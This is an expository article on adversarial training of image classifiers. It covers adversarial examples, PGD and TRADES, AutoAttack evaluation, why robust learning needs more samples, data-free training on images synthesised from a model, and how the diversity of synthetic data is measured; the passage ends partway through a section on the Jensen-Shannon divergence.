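# Sample diversity and the robustness gained from synthetic data in adversarial training

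## Adversarial training and the three sources of extra data

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, resist small malicious changes to its inputs. During training, an attack algorithm alters each input, within a fixed limit, to make the model fail, and the model learns to give the right answer anyway. This takes much more data than ordinary training. Sometimes the original data are unavailable, as can happen with hospital scans, and a developer who has only the trained model can then synthesise substitute images from it. Models trained on these substitutes are less robust than models trained on real images. A common explanation is that the substitutes lack diversity. This explanation rests on several claims, and experiments bear on each of them.

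### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a neural network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer. They found one for every image they tried. In one set of photographs, the network classified every altered image as an ostrich, although a person could hardly tell it from the original. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, but 51% of them were still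 classified correctly.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that such small changes matter because their effects add up. For small changes to an image, a network behaves much like a weighted sum of the pixel values. If an attacker shifts each of *n* values by a small amount ε, always in the direction that pushes the sum the same way, and the weights have average size *m*, the sum moves by ε*mn*. The total effect therefore grows with the number of values. An image from CIFAR-10, the collection of small colour photographs in ten classes used in most of this research, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker can shift 3,072 values.

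The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much the attacker can change an image. Most studies apply it to the largest change in any single value (the ℓ∞ norm). Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the standard budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255, lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the usual budget is 4/255. Some studies instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole change (the ℓ2 norm), which allows large changes to a few pixels. Either budget only roughly approximates what a person would not notice. For example, rotating a picture by a few degrees exceeds either budget, but people would still recognize what it shows.

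### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form it still has, a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, δ the change, θ the network's weights, and *L* the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the change within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer minimum is the training, a search for weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

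Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2, a pixel value of 100 may end anywhere between 92 and 108.

1. The attack starts from a random point inside the budget, say 103 for this pixel, with a separate random start for every other value in the image.
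2. It runs the altered image through the network and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which a small change to each value would raise the loss.
3. It keeps only the sign of that direction and moves each value by 2. If the sign for this pixel is positive, 103 becomes 105.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with a fresh gradient. The pixel goes to 107, and then to 109, which is outside the budget, so the attack sets it back to 108. This setting back is the "projection".

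After seven rounds, the network trains on the altered image with its original label and updates its weights. The next time that image comes up, the attack starts over against the new weights, so the network never sees a fixed set of altered images it could memorise.

Adversarial training greatly improved robustness but reduced accuracy on clean images. After ordinary training, the network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 95.2% of clean test images. After adversarial training, it correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images altered by a 20-step PGD attack.

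Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned this price into a dial. Their method, TRADES, splits the objective in two:

$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),\, y) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(f(x),\, f(x'))\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the clean image and the attacked one, and 1/λ sets the weight of this penalty. On CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 lifted accuracy under a PGD attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and cut clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. Because the second term does not contain the label *y*, an image without a trustworthy label can still train the network to keep its output stable under attack, which matters a great deal for synthetic data.

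### Measuring robustness, and losing it again

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) showed that PGD can be weak because its step size is fixed and because the usual loss can go flat. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow, even if there are adversarial examples nearby. One published CIFAR-10 model kept 79.67% accuracy against an improved PGD with the usual loss, but only 40.22% once Croce and Hein added three other attacks.

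AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that does not flatten when the model is extremely confident. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the model's classification. The last, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, and the attacks need no tuning. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. They recommended it as a minimal test, which is appropriate because a stronger attack could lower the measured accuracy but not raise it.

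AutoAttack has since become the standard, largely through RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by it. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% at a budget of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust of the 98 models in the same category reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% on clean images. Both figures are below the 99.5% that the best ordinary classifier scores on clean images.

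Part of the difficulty is robust overfitting. Ordinary networks can usually keep training long after they fit their training images perfectly without losing test accuracy. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that adversarially trained networks do lose robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, and fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as the loss on the training images kept falling. On ImageNet, it fell from 37.3% to about 14.5%. The simplest remedy is to stop training at the peak, which alone brought plain PGD training level with TRADES. Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights and several ways of cutting up or blending the training images, but none clearly beat stopping early. The one exception was a method that added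 unlabelled images, which was more robust at its best but varied widely from one pass over the data to the next.

That exception suggests a shortage of data, and the wider literature supports this explanation. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and concluded that a model needs more training samples to be both accurate and robust than to be accurate alone. A theorem proves this for some simple distributions.

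### Where more data can come from

The obvious source is more real data. For CIFAR-10, researchers took extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection CIFAR-10 came from. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) reported that the best model at the time reached 65.87% robust accuracy with these images and 57.14% without them. The collection's owners have withdrawn it because it contained offensive images.

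Gowal and colleagues wanted to do without extra real data. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into pictures, only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They drew new images from it, labeled them with an ordinary classifier, and trained a robust classifier on a mixture of real and generated images. Their best model reached 66.10%, slightly above the record with extra real data. (All three figures come from AutoAttack plus one further attack.) This second source has grown greatly since. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists 55.27% for a network trained without generated images and 67.31% for one of similar size trained with 20 million, although the second network also trained for 2,400 epochs rather than 200.

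A generator of this kind is trained on all the real training images, but for the third source the developer has no data, only a trained classifier called the teacher. In a procedure called model inversion, an optimiser starts with random noise and adjusts it until the teacher responds to it as it would to a real image. The developer then trains a second network, the student, adversarially on the resulting images. The two kinds of image are easily confused because both are called "synthetic data", but the success of diffusion models is little evidence of what a classifier's weights alone can yield.

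This third source is a last resort for when neither of the others is available. *DataFreeShield* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case. An organisation trains a model on medical or biometric records and publishes the weights but keeps the records private. The published model has no protection against adversarial examples. A user who wants a robust version cannot get more records of the same kind, and cannot train a generator without real data.

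Lee and colleagues tested whether a different real dataset could replace the original training data. They trained classifiers on one biomedical image collection and then trained them adversarially on another, using the original classifier's outputs as labels. Apart from a few pairings with slight gains, the classifiers stayed far less robust than those trained adversarially on their own data. Public images from outside medicine did no better in most cases. With ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255, training on these public images gave a robust accuracy of 0.00% on tissue, blood-cell and pathology images, but 36.53% on organ scans, so such images can sometimes help. Images synthesised from the model itself gave 31.57%, 19.29%, 25.38% and 42.56% on the same four collections, respectively.

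Those gains are real, but they still fall short of what real data deliver. On CIFAR-10, where the two can be compared, the best student of Lee and colleagues had 43.73% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. The network in Huang and colleagues' list that trained only on the real images had 55.27% at 8/255. Any change to an image allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so that network would score at least as high at the smaller budget. The gap is therefore at least 11.5 points, and probably much larger.

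### The argument from diversity

Lee and colleagues give two reasons why adversarial training on synthetic images does badly. The first is limited diversity, and the second is the distribution gap, the difference between the distributions of synthetic and real images. Their argument about diversity has four premises, the last of which concerns techniques that predate their own proposed remedy.

1. Robust training needs more samples than ordinary training.
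2. Extra samples help only if they differ, both from one another and from what the training set already contains.
3. Samples made without access to real data do not differ enough.
4. Existing techniques for making such samples more varied do not repair this.

If all four hold, low diversity limits the robustness that a model can gain without real data. To show that low diversity is the main limit, one would also have to show that the distribution gap, and any other difference between synthetic and real images, reduces robustness less.

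## Why robust training needs more samples than ordinary training

The argument from diversity assumes that a model needs more training samples to become robust than to become accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple artificial distribution and looked for the same pattern in image datasets. They compared sample complexity, the number of training samples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy, with and without an attacker.

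### The Gaussian model

Their main model has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and each input is a list of *d* numbers. The average input of class +1 is a list μ that the learner does not know, and the average of class −1 is its mirror image, −μ. To make a data point, toss a fair coin for the label *y* and add noise to the average of that class:

$$x = y\mu + \sigma g$$

Here *g* is a list of *d* independent standard normal numbers, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The Euclidean length of μ is √*d*, so a typical entry of μ has a size of about 1.

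Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to *d*^(1/4). When *d* is large, the noise in each value is then much larger than the signal, so the class can't be reliably identified from any single value, but it can be from all the values together. They proved that one labelled sample is enough, with high probability, to learn a classifier that errs on at most 1% of new inputs. The classifier is linear, and its weights *w* are the sample multiplied by its label. It assigns a new input to class +1 if the weighted sum of the input's values is positive.

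With *n* samples, the weights are the average of all the samples, each multiplied by its label:

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\, g'$$

The list *g′* is again standard normal noise. The weights are therefore the true pattern μ plus an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, because the noise is independent across samples.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, give exact error rates for any linear classifier in this model. Expressed as accuracies, they are:

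$$\text{clean} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right), \qquad \text{robust} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below *z*, ‖*w*‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weights, and ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. The two formulas differ only in the term ε‖*w*‖₁. The best attack moves every input value by ε in the direction that reduces the classifier's margin, and moving a value with weight *wᵢ* reduces the margin by ε|*wᵢ*|.

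The square root of the dimension comes out of these formulas in a few steps.

1. The signal *w*·μ is about *d*, because μ·μ = *d* and the errors in *w* mostly cancel.
2. With one sample, the random noise in a new input changes the weighted sum by about σ²√*d*. The signal is √*d*/σ² times as large, and this ratio stays constant if σ grows as *d*^(1/4). One sample therefore remains enough for clean accuracy however large *d* becomes.
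3. The attack does not cancel. With one sample, *w* is mostly error, and its average absolute entry is about 0.8σ. The attacker can lower the weighted sum by 0.8εσ*d*, which exceeds the signal *d* as soon as 0.8εσ is greater than 1.
4. With *n* samples, the errors are smaller by a factor of √*n*, so the signal survives if 0.8εσ/√*n* is below 1. This requires *n* to exceed about 0.64ε²σ². Since σ² grows as √*d*, so does the number of samples.

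This is the adding-up of small changes that Goodfellow and colleagues described, applied to the mistakes in the weights.

As a worked example, take *d* = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Let every entry of μ be +1 or −1, set σ to 4.8, and let the attacker move each value by 0.5, half the size of an entry of μ. (This budget is on the model's own scale and has no direct counterpart in pixel values.) The formulas then give these accuracies for a typical draw of the training samples:

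| Training samples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 1.2% |
| 5 | above 99.99% | 60% |
| 10 | above 99.99% | 95.5% |
| 14 | above 99.99% | 99.2% |

One sample gives 99% clean accuracy, but it takes 14 to reach 99% under attack. The gap widens with dimension. ImageNet inputs are commonly 224 × 224 pixels with three color channels, or 150,528 values, 49 times as many as in this example. If σ rises so that one sample still gives 99% clean accuracy, the number of samples needed for robust accuracy above 50% goes from 5 to 32. This is close to the sevenfold increase expected if the number grows with the square root of the dimension.

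### A limit on every learning algorithm

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid the need for extra samples for all μ. They draw the entries of μ at random from a standard normal distribution and consider any procedure that turns *n* samples into a classifier. If *n* is below a constant times ε²√*d*/log *d*, the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/*d*), which is close to the error of random guessing. Apart from the logarithm, this threshold matches the number of samples with which the simple averaging classifier succeeds.

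The proof uses a single attack that works against every algorithm. After seeing *n* samples, the best guess at μ is their average (each multiplied by its label), shrunk by the factor *n*/(σ² + *n*). When *n* is small, every entry of this guess is small too. The attacker subtracts the guess from each input of class +1 and adds it to each input of class −1. For anyone who knows only the training samples, the two classes now have the same distribution, so no classifier can separate them. The attack is possible as long as every entry of the guess fits within the budget, and more samples help by making the entries too large to fit.

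These theorems show how fast the number of samples needed grows, but they do not give a usable estimate of that number. With the constants in the proof and the settings of the worked example, the lower bound is 0.09 samples, which rules out nothing. It would rule out learning from one sample only if inputs had more than a million values. The upper bound is also loose. It holds for σ up to about 0.23 at this dimension and requires 64ε²√*d* samples, which is 222 for ε = 0.25, although the exact formula shows that one sample is enough.

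### A second model, in which the classifier matters

In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, the Bernoulli model, every value is either +1 or −1, as in a pure black-and-white image. The two classes have fixed, opposite patterns, and each value of an input matches its class pattern with probability ½ + τ. One sample can again be enough for ordinary accuracy. With 3,072 values, their bound guarantees 99% accuracy if τ is about 0.165, meaning each value matches the pattern about two-thirds of the time.

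Linear classifiers also need more samples to be robust. At budgets of the same order as τ, the number they need grows roughly as √*d*. At budgets above 3τ (about 0.5 here), every linear classifier misclassifies at least a sixth of the attacked inputs, no matter how many samples it is trained on.

In the Bernoulli model, knowing the right form of classifier removes the need for extra data. Before applying the weights, this classifier uses a simple non-linear step that replaces each positive value with +1 and each negative value with −1. An attacker who can change each value by less than 1 cannot push it across zero, so the rounding undoes every such attack, and one sample is enough for robust accuracy as well as ordinary accuracy. Two distributions that are equally easy for ordinary learning can therefore differ greatly in how many samples robust learning needs.

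### The same comparison on images

Schmidt and colleagues trained networks adversarially on three image collections. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, robust accuracy was around 90% on test images, close to its level on training images. On CIFAR-10, the network classified almost all its training images correctly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%, about 50 points lower. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so it was mostly robustness that failed to generalize to new images.

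They then trained on random subsets of each collection, keeping the classes balanced and making each larger subset contain the smaller ones. For every subset size and attack strength, they recorded the best accuracy any of their settings achieved against a 20-step PGD attack. On all three collections, reaching a given robust accuracy took considerably more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. The difference was clearest on SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, where clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

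The Bernoulli model's result also held on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of the network with fixed thresholds, the network needed far fewer images to become robust. At a budget of 0.1, this change alone brought it close to the best published results of the time. Thresholds made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour photographs have many intermediate values.

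These experiments support the premise more directly than the theorems do, because they use real images and deep networks. Their relevance to synthetic data is limited, however, because every added image was a new photograph, so the number of images and their variety increased together.

### Bounds that do not assume a particular distribution

Two papers from 2018 approached the question through Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels. To compute it, one gives each training input a random label of +1 or −1, finds the classifier in the family whose outputs agree best with those labels, and averages that agreement over many such labellings. If the complexity is high, a good fit to the training data means little, because the family could have fitted any labels. If it is low, the error on new data must be close to the error on the training data.

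Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, computed how much an attacker raises this quantity for linear classifiers. Let *R* be the ordinary complexity and *R*_adv the complexity under an attack with budget ε. Suppose the weights satisfy ‖*w*‖ₚ ≤ *W*, where *p* says which measure of length the limit applies to, and let 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1. Then, for some constant *c* between 0 and 1:

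$$\max\Big\{R,\; c\,\varepsilon W\frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt{n}}\Big\} \;\le\; R_{\text{adv}} \;\le\; R + \varepsilon W\frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the weights (*p* = 2), the attack adds a term of up to ε*W*√(*d*/*n*), so *n* must grow in proportion to *d* to keep that term constant. If the limit applies to the sum of the absolute weights (*p* = 1), the added term does not depend on *d*. For neural networks, Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound that also contains ε√(*d*/*n*).

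They tested the effect of dimension on MNIST with linear classifiers and 1,000 training images. They shrank the images from 784 pixels to 196 and enlarged them to 3,136, rescaling the pixel values so that each image kept its Euclidean length. The gap between robust error on training images and on test images grew with the dimension. Penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values reduced the gap, as the formula suggests.

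Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, reached a milder conclusion from similar mathematics. In their bound, the attack adds only a term of order ε/√*n*, and they describe the effect of attacks on generalisation as "somewhat limited". The two results are compatible because Khim and Loh assume a limit on the sum of the absolute weights, which can be up to √*d* times the weights' Euclidean length, so the dimension is hidden in their constant. They also prove only upper bounds, which can show that a certain number of samples is enough but not that fewer would fail.

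For photographs, the complexity bounds may imply only a small penalty. Enlarging a photograph adds pixels of the same brightness, so its Euclidean length grows with √*d*, and the ordinary complexity does too. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and have a root mean square of 0.5, an attack with a budget of 8/255 adds less than a tenth to the ordinary complexity of a linear classifier with weights of limited Euclidean length. That increase could hardly explain the 50-point gap on CIFAR-10. The bounds show that robust learning is never easier by this measure and that the penalty can be large in some settings, but the strongest evidence that it is large for photographs comes from experiments.

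### The extra samples do not need labels

The stability term in TRADES can already be computed without labels. Carmon and colleagues showed that, in the Gaussian model, all the additional samples needed for robustness can be unlabelled. Their procedure, self-training, uses a few labelled samples to train a rough classifier, then uses that classifier to predict labels for a large unlabelled set. The final weights are the average of the unlabelled samples, each multiplied by its predicted label.

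Wrong guesses do little harm. If a third of the labels are wrong, the wrong third cancels half of the correct two-thirds, and the average still contains a third of μ. The random noise shrinks towards zero as the set grows, so the weights align more closely with μ. Carmon and colleagues proved that self-training reaches a robust error of at most 0.1% with only as many labels as a learner needs for modest clean accuracy. Their guarantee requires 72 times as many inputs as the corresponding guarantee for fully labelled data, but this factor stays the same as *d* grows.

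The unlabelled inputs have to be relevant. Carmon and colleagues also considered a mixture in which only a fraction α of the unlabelled samples carries any signal. Training then requires 1/α times as many relevant samples. If half of the set is irrelevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant samples, and so four times as many samples in total.

For CIFAR-10, they selected 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, labelled them with an ordinary classifier, and trained on them with a version of TRADES. Compared with TRADES without the extra images, robust accuracy under their strongest PGD attack rose from 55.4% to 62.5%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. These figures predate AutoAttack. The first 100,000 extra images provided roughly half of the gain. When they kept only 8,000 of the original 50,000 labels, along with the unlabelled images, the network was still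 more robust than one trained on the 50,000 labelled images alone.

SVHN allowed a cleaner test, because its extra images have true labels that the experimenters could hide. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with the 73,000 core training images, 86.0% with another 531,000 images without their labels, and 86.4% with the labels restored, so nearly all of the benefit came from the images rather than the labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10, where unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that, given enough unlabelled data, robust learning in a Gaussian mixture can be almost as easy as ordinary learning.

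This makes generated images, whose labels are also only guesses, a plausible substitute for real ones. But Carmon and colleagues found that not every way of enlarging a training set improves robustness. They tried two popular data augmentation methods, which alter existing training images, for instance by cutting out patches. Both clearly improved clean accuracy but added essentially nothing to robust accuracy.

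### The gap depends on the distribution

Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems may not carry over to photographs, which are not Gaussian mixtures. The noise in real images may be much weaker than in their model, and an algorithm could succeed on the patterns that occur in practice while failing on most others. In the worked example, lowering the noise level σ from 4.8 to 0.23 makes one sample enough for robustness as well.

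Other theoretical work confirms that the gap can be large, small or absent. Xiong and colleagues describe several such results:

- Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied linear classifiers and found a gap proportional to the dimension when the attacker's budget is similar to the distance between the classes. When the budget is much smaller than that distance, the gap disappears.
- Gourdeau and colleagues studied simple logical rules on lists of binary values. The number of samples grows as a polynomial in *d* while the attacker can change fewer than about log *d* values, and faster than any polynomial beyond that.
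- Cullina and colleagues found that the VC dimension of linear classifiers, an older measure of how much a family can fit, is the same with and without an attacker. The general upper bound on the number of samples is therefore the same too, although this does not extend to all other classifiers.

In response to the VC dimension result, Yin and colleagues argue that VC dimension usually depends on the number of parameters and that Rademacher complexity often gives tighter bounds. In any case, equal upper bounds on sample size do not show that robust and ordinary training need the same number of samples.

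Robust training therefore does not always need many more samples than ordinary training. It may need little additional data when the classes are well separated, or when the images are nearly binary and the network is suitable. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, however, the experiments showed a gap, and extra images narrowed it.

### Why the theorems count independent samples

All the sample counts for the Gaussian model assume that the samples are independent draws from the true distribution. The averaging step needs this assumption because the error in the weights shrinks by √*n* only if the noise in one sample is independent of the noise in the others. Images generated by a single trained model may well share some errors, and averaging does not remove an error that all the images share.

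The following calculation is an illustration and not a result from any of these papers. Suppose that the noise in any two samples has correlation *r*. The variance of the noise in the average of *n* samples is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)r\big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

so the *n* samples are worth only *n*_eff independent ones. If *r* = 0, every sample counts in full. If *r* = 0.1, a set of 60,000 samples is worth 60,000/6,000.9, or about 10. No set with this correlation, however large, can be worth more than 1/*r* = 10.

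In the worked example with 3,072 values, 10 independent samples gave a clean accuracy above 99.99% and a robust accuracy of 95.5%. A learner with 60,000 correlated samples would get the same result and could never reach the 99% robust accuracy that 14 independent samples give. With *r* = 0.2, correlated samples would be worth at most 5 independent ones, which would limit robust accuracy to 60% while clean accuracy stayed above 99.99%. Shared errors can therefore limit robustness without noticeably lowering clean accuracy.

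The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and a deep network does more than average its training images, so these percentages do not predict results with real synthetic data. But the calculation shows that adding samples can help very little when they share errors. Doubling the set from 60,000 to 120,000 samples would increase the equivalent number of independent samples only from 9.998 to 9.999.

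## What diversity means and how it is measured

The argument from diversity also assumes that extra samples help only if they differ. To test this on real images, researchers need to measure difference, but the several measures in common use often give conflicting results.

*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the fidelity of a synthetic set, which is how closely individual samples resemble real ones, from its diversity, which is how much of the variety of the real data it contains. Diversity in this sense is relative to the real data, so a million images of random static contain none of the variety of photographs, even though they all differ from one another. Gowal and colleagues also want new samples to complement the training set, which means coming from the same distribution as the training images without duplicating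 them.

### Four cases that separate these properties

Exact duplicates make a dataset larger but not more diverse. If a developer expands a synthetic set to contain ten copies of each image, one pass over the larger set amounts to ten passes over the original.

Blurry images can still be diverse. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images of each class, which captures the average image and how the pixel values vary together. They then drew 100,000 new images per class from it. The new images were extremely blurry but varied, and adding them raised robust accuracy by 0.93 percentage points when 80% of each training batch was still real. Robust accuracy dropped when real images made up less than half of the batch. Blurry images are therefore tolerable when mixed with enough real ones, but a developer without data has no real images to mix in.

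High-fidelity images can still lack diversity within a class. A generator might make flawless pictures of all ten CIFAR-10 classes but only ever show horses from the side, and counting images per class would not reveal this. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, found a similar tendency in real generators. They divided the real images of each class into typical ones, which are the nearest neighbour of at least one other image, and unusual ones, which are not. Generated images resembled the typical group more closely, and classifiers did worse on the unusual group. The definition of "typical" may partly explain the resemblance. An image that is another's nearest neighbour tends to lie near the centre of its class, so new real photographs might also resemble the typical group more closely.

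Mixtures of two training images are harder to judge. Mixup blends two images pixel by pixel, and CutMix pastes a patch of one onto the other. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images form about 1.25 billion pairs, so many distinct mixtures are possible, but all their content comes from the original images. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, blending would leave the learner's weights unchanged, because the average of all pairwise blends equals the average of the original samples (each multiplied by its label). Gowal and colleagues argue similarly that altered copies of a diverse training set are diverse but not complementary.

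### Recall and coverage

Recall and coverage both rely on neighbourhoods. The neighbourhood of a point is a ball around it that reaches as far as its *k*-th nearest neighbour in its own set. Recall, in the version that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed in 2019, is the share of real points that lie in the neighbourhood of at least one generated point. Coverage, which Naeem and colleagues introduced as a replacement, is the share of real points whose own neighbourhood contains at least one generated point. With real points *X*₁ to *X_N*, generated points *Y_j*, and *B*ₖ(·) for a neighbourhood:

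$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[X_i \in B_k(Y_j)\text{ for some } j\big], \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[Y_j \in B_k(X_i)\text{ for some } j\big]$$

This seemingly minor difference can change the result completely. Suppose the real data are the ten points 0, 1, 2, …, 9 on a line, a generator has produced 0, 0.1 and 20, and *k* is 1. The generator has reproduced one end of the data and added a stray point.

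1. The generated points 0 and 0.1 are each other's nearest neighbours, so their neighbourhoods have a radius of only 0.1. The nearest neighbour of 20 is 0.1, so its neighbourhood has a radius of 19.9 and runs from 0.1 to 39.9.
2. This huge neighbourhood takes in the real points 1 to 9. The real point 0 lies in the neighbourhood of the generated 0. Recall is therefore 10/10, or 1.0.
3. Every real point has a neighbourhood of radius 1. The generated points 0 and 0.1 fall in the neighbourhoods of the real points 0 and 1 and in no others, and 20 falls in none. Coverage is therefore 2/10, or 0.2.

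Without the stray point, recall would be 0.1 and coverage would still be 0.2. A single bad sample thus raises recall tenfold.

Outliers also inflate recall on images. Naeem and colleagues gradually added outliers, which were more distorted than the other images, to sets of generated faces and bedrooms. Recall rose by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%. In another test, they used real handwritten digits as the "generated" set and gradually increased the share of zeros. Recall hardly changed until zeros made up more than 90% of the set, but coverage fell gradually. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Lee and colleagues applied Mixup or CutMix to images synthesised from the largest of their three CIFAR-10 networks, recall rose and coverage fell.

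Coverage also has weaknesses. One generated point is enough for a neighbourhood to count as covered, so in the example above the three points 1, 4 and 7 would give a coverage of 0.9. In *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models*, Park and Kim (2023) constructed a case in which coverage stayed at 1 while the generated set became steadily more diverse, then dropped to 0 once the generated points left the real neighbourhoods.

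Coverage also depends on the number of samples. Naeem and colleagues derived the score to expect from a perfect generator, one that draws from exactly the real distribution. For large sets of *N* real and *M* generated samples, it is approximately

$$1 - \left(\frac{N}{N+M}\right)^{k}$$

With the recommended *k* = 5 and equally large real and generated sets, a generator that matches the real distribution exactly has an expected coverage of 0.97. If the generated set is only a tenth as large as the real one, the expected coverage is 0.38. Coverage scores are therefore comparable only between sets of the same size.

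The choice of *k* matters just as much. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) measured the coverage of a recent image generator on ImageNet, using 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images. Coverage was 0.50 with *k* = 1, 0.88 with *k* = 3 and 0.97 with *k* = 5. The formula gives the same three values for a perfect generator, although the paper presents them as a sign that coverage is unreliable. The more serious problem is that coverage could not distinguish this generator from real photographs, even though the paper's proposed replacement ranks it behind several other generators.

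### Comparing proportions

A generated set can contain every kind of image but in the wrong proportions. *On GANs and GMMs* (Richardson and Weiss, 2018) introduced the number of statistically different bins (NDB) to detect this. The method uses *k*-means clustering to sort the real images into *K* bins of similar images, then assigns each generated image to the bin with the nearest centre. For each bin, a two-sample test compares the share of real images with the share of generated ones. NDB is the number of bins in which the two shares differ significantly, so lower is better. If both sets come from the same distribution, about 5% of the bins should still differ by chance at the usual 0.05 significance level.

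Using 100 bins on photographs of celebrities, Richardson and Weiss found that 12% of the bins differed for real test images, compared with 42% to 94% for images from four generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators of the time. The bins also showed that one of the GANs produced too few faces from some groups and too many from others. These groups reflected features such as sunglasses, hats and pose.

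NDB does not measure how large each difference is, and it becomes stricter as the sets grow. Suppose a bin holds 1% of the real images and 0.8% of the generated ones. With 1,000 images in each set, the difference is 0.5 standard errors, and the bin does not count as different. With 60,000, the difference is 3.7 standard errors, and the bin counts as much as one with no generated images.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) uses the sizes of the differences. If *P* and *Q* are the lists of real and generated shares per bin, and *A* is their average, then

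$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_b P_b \ln\frac{P_b}{A_b} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_b Q_b \ln\frac{Q_b}{A_b}$$

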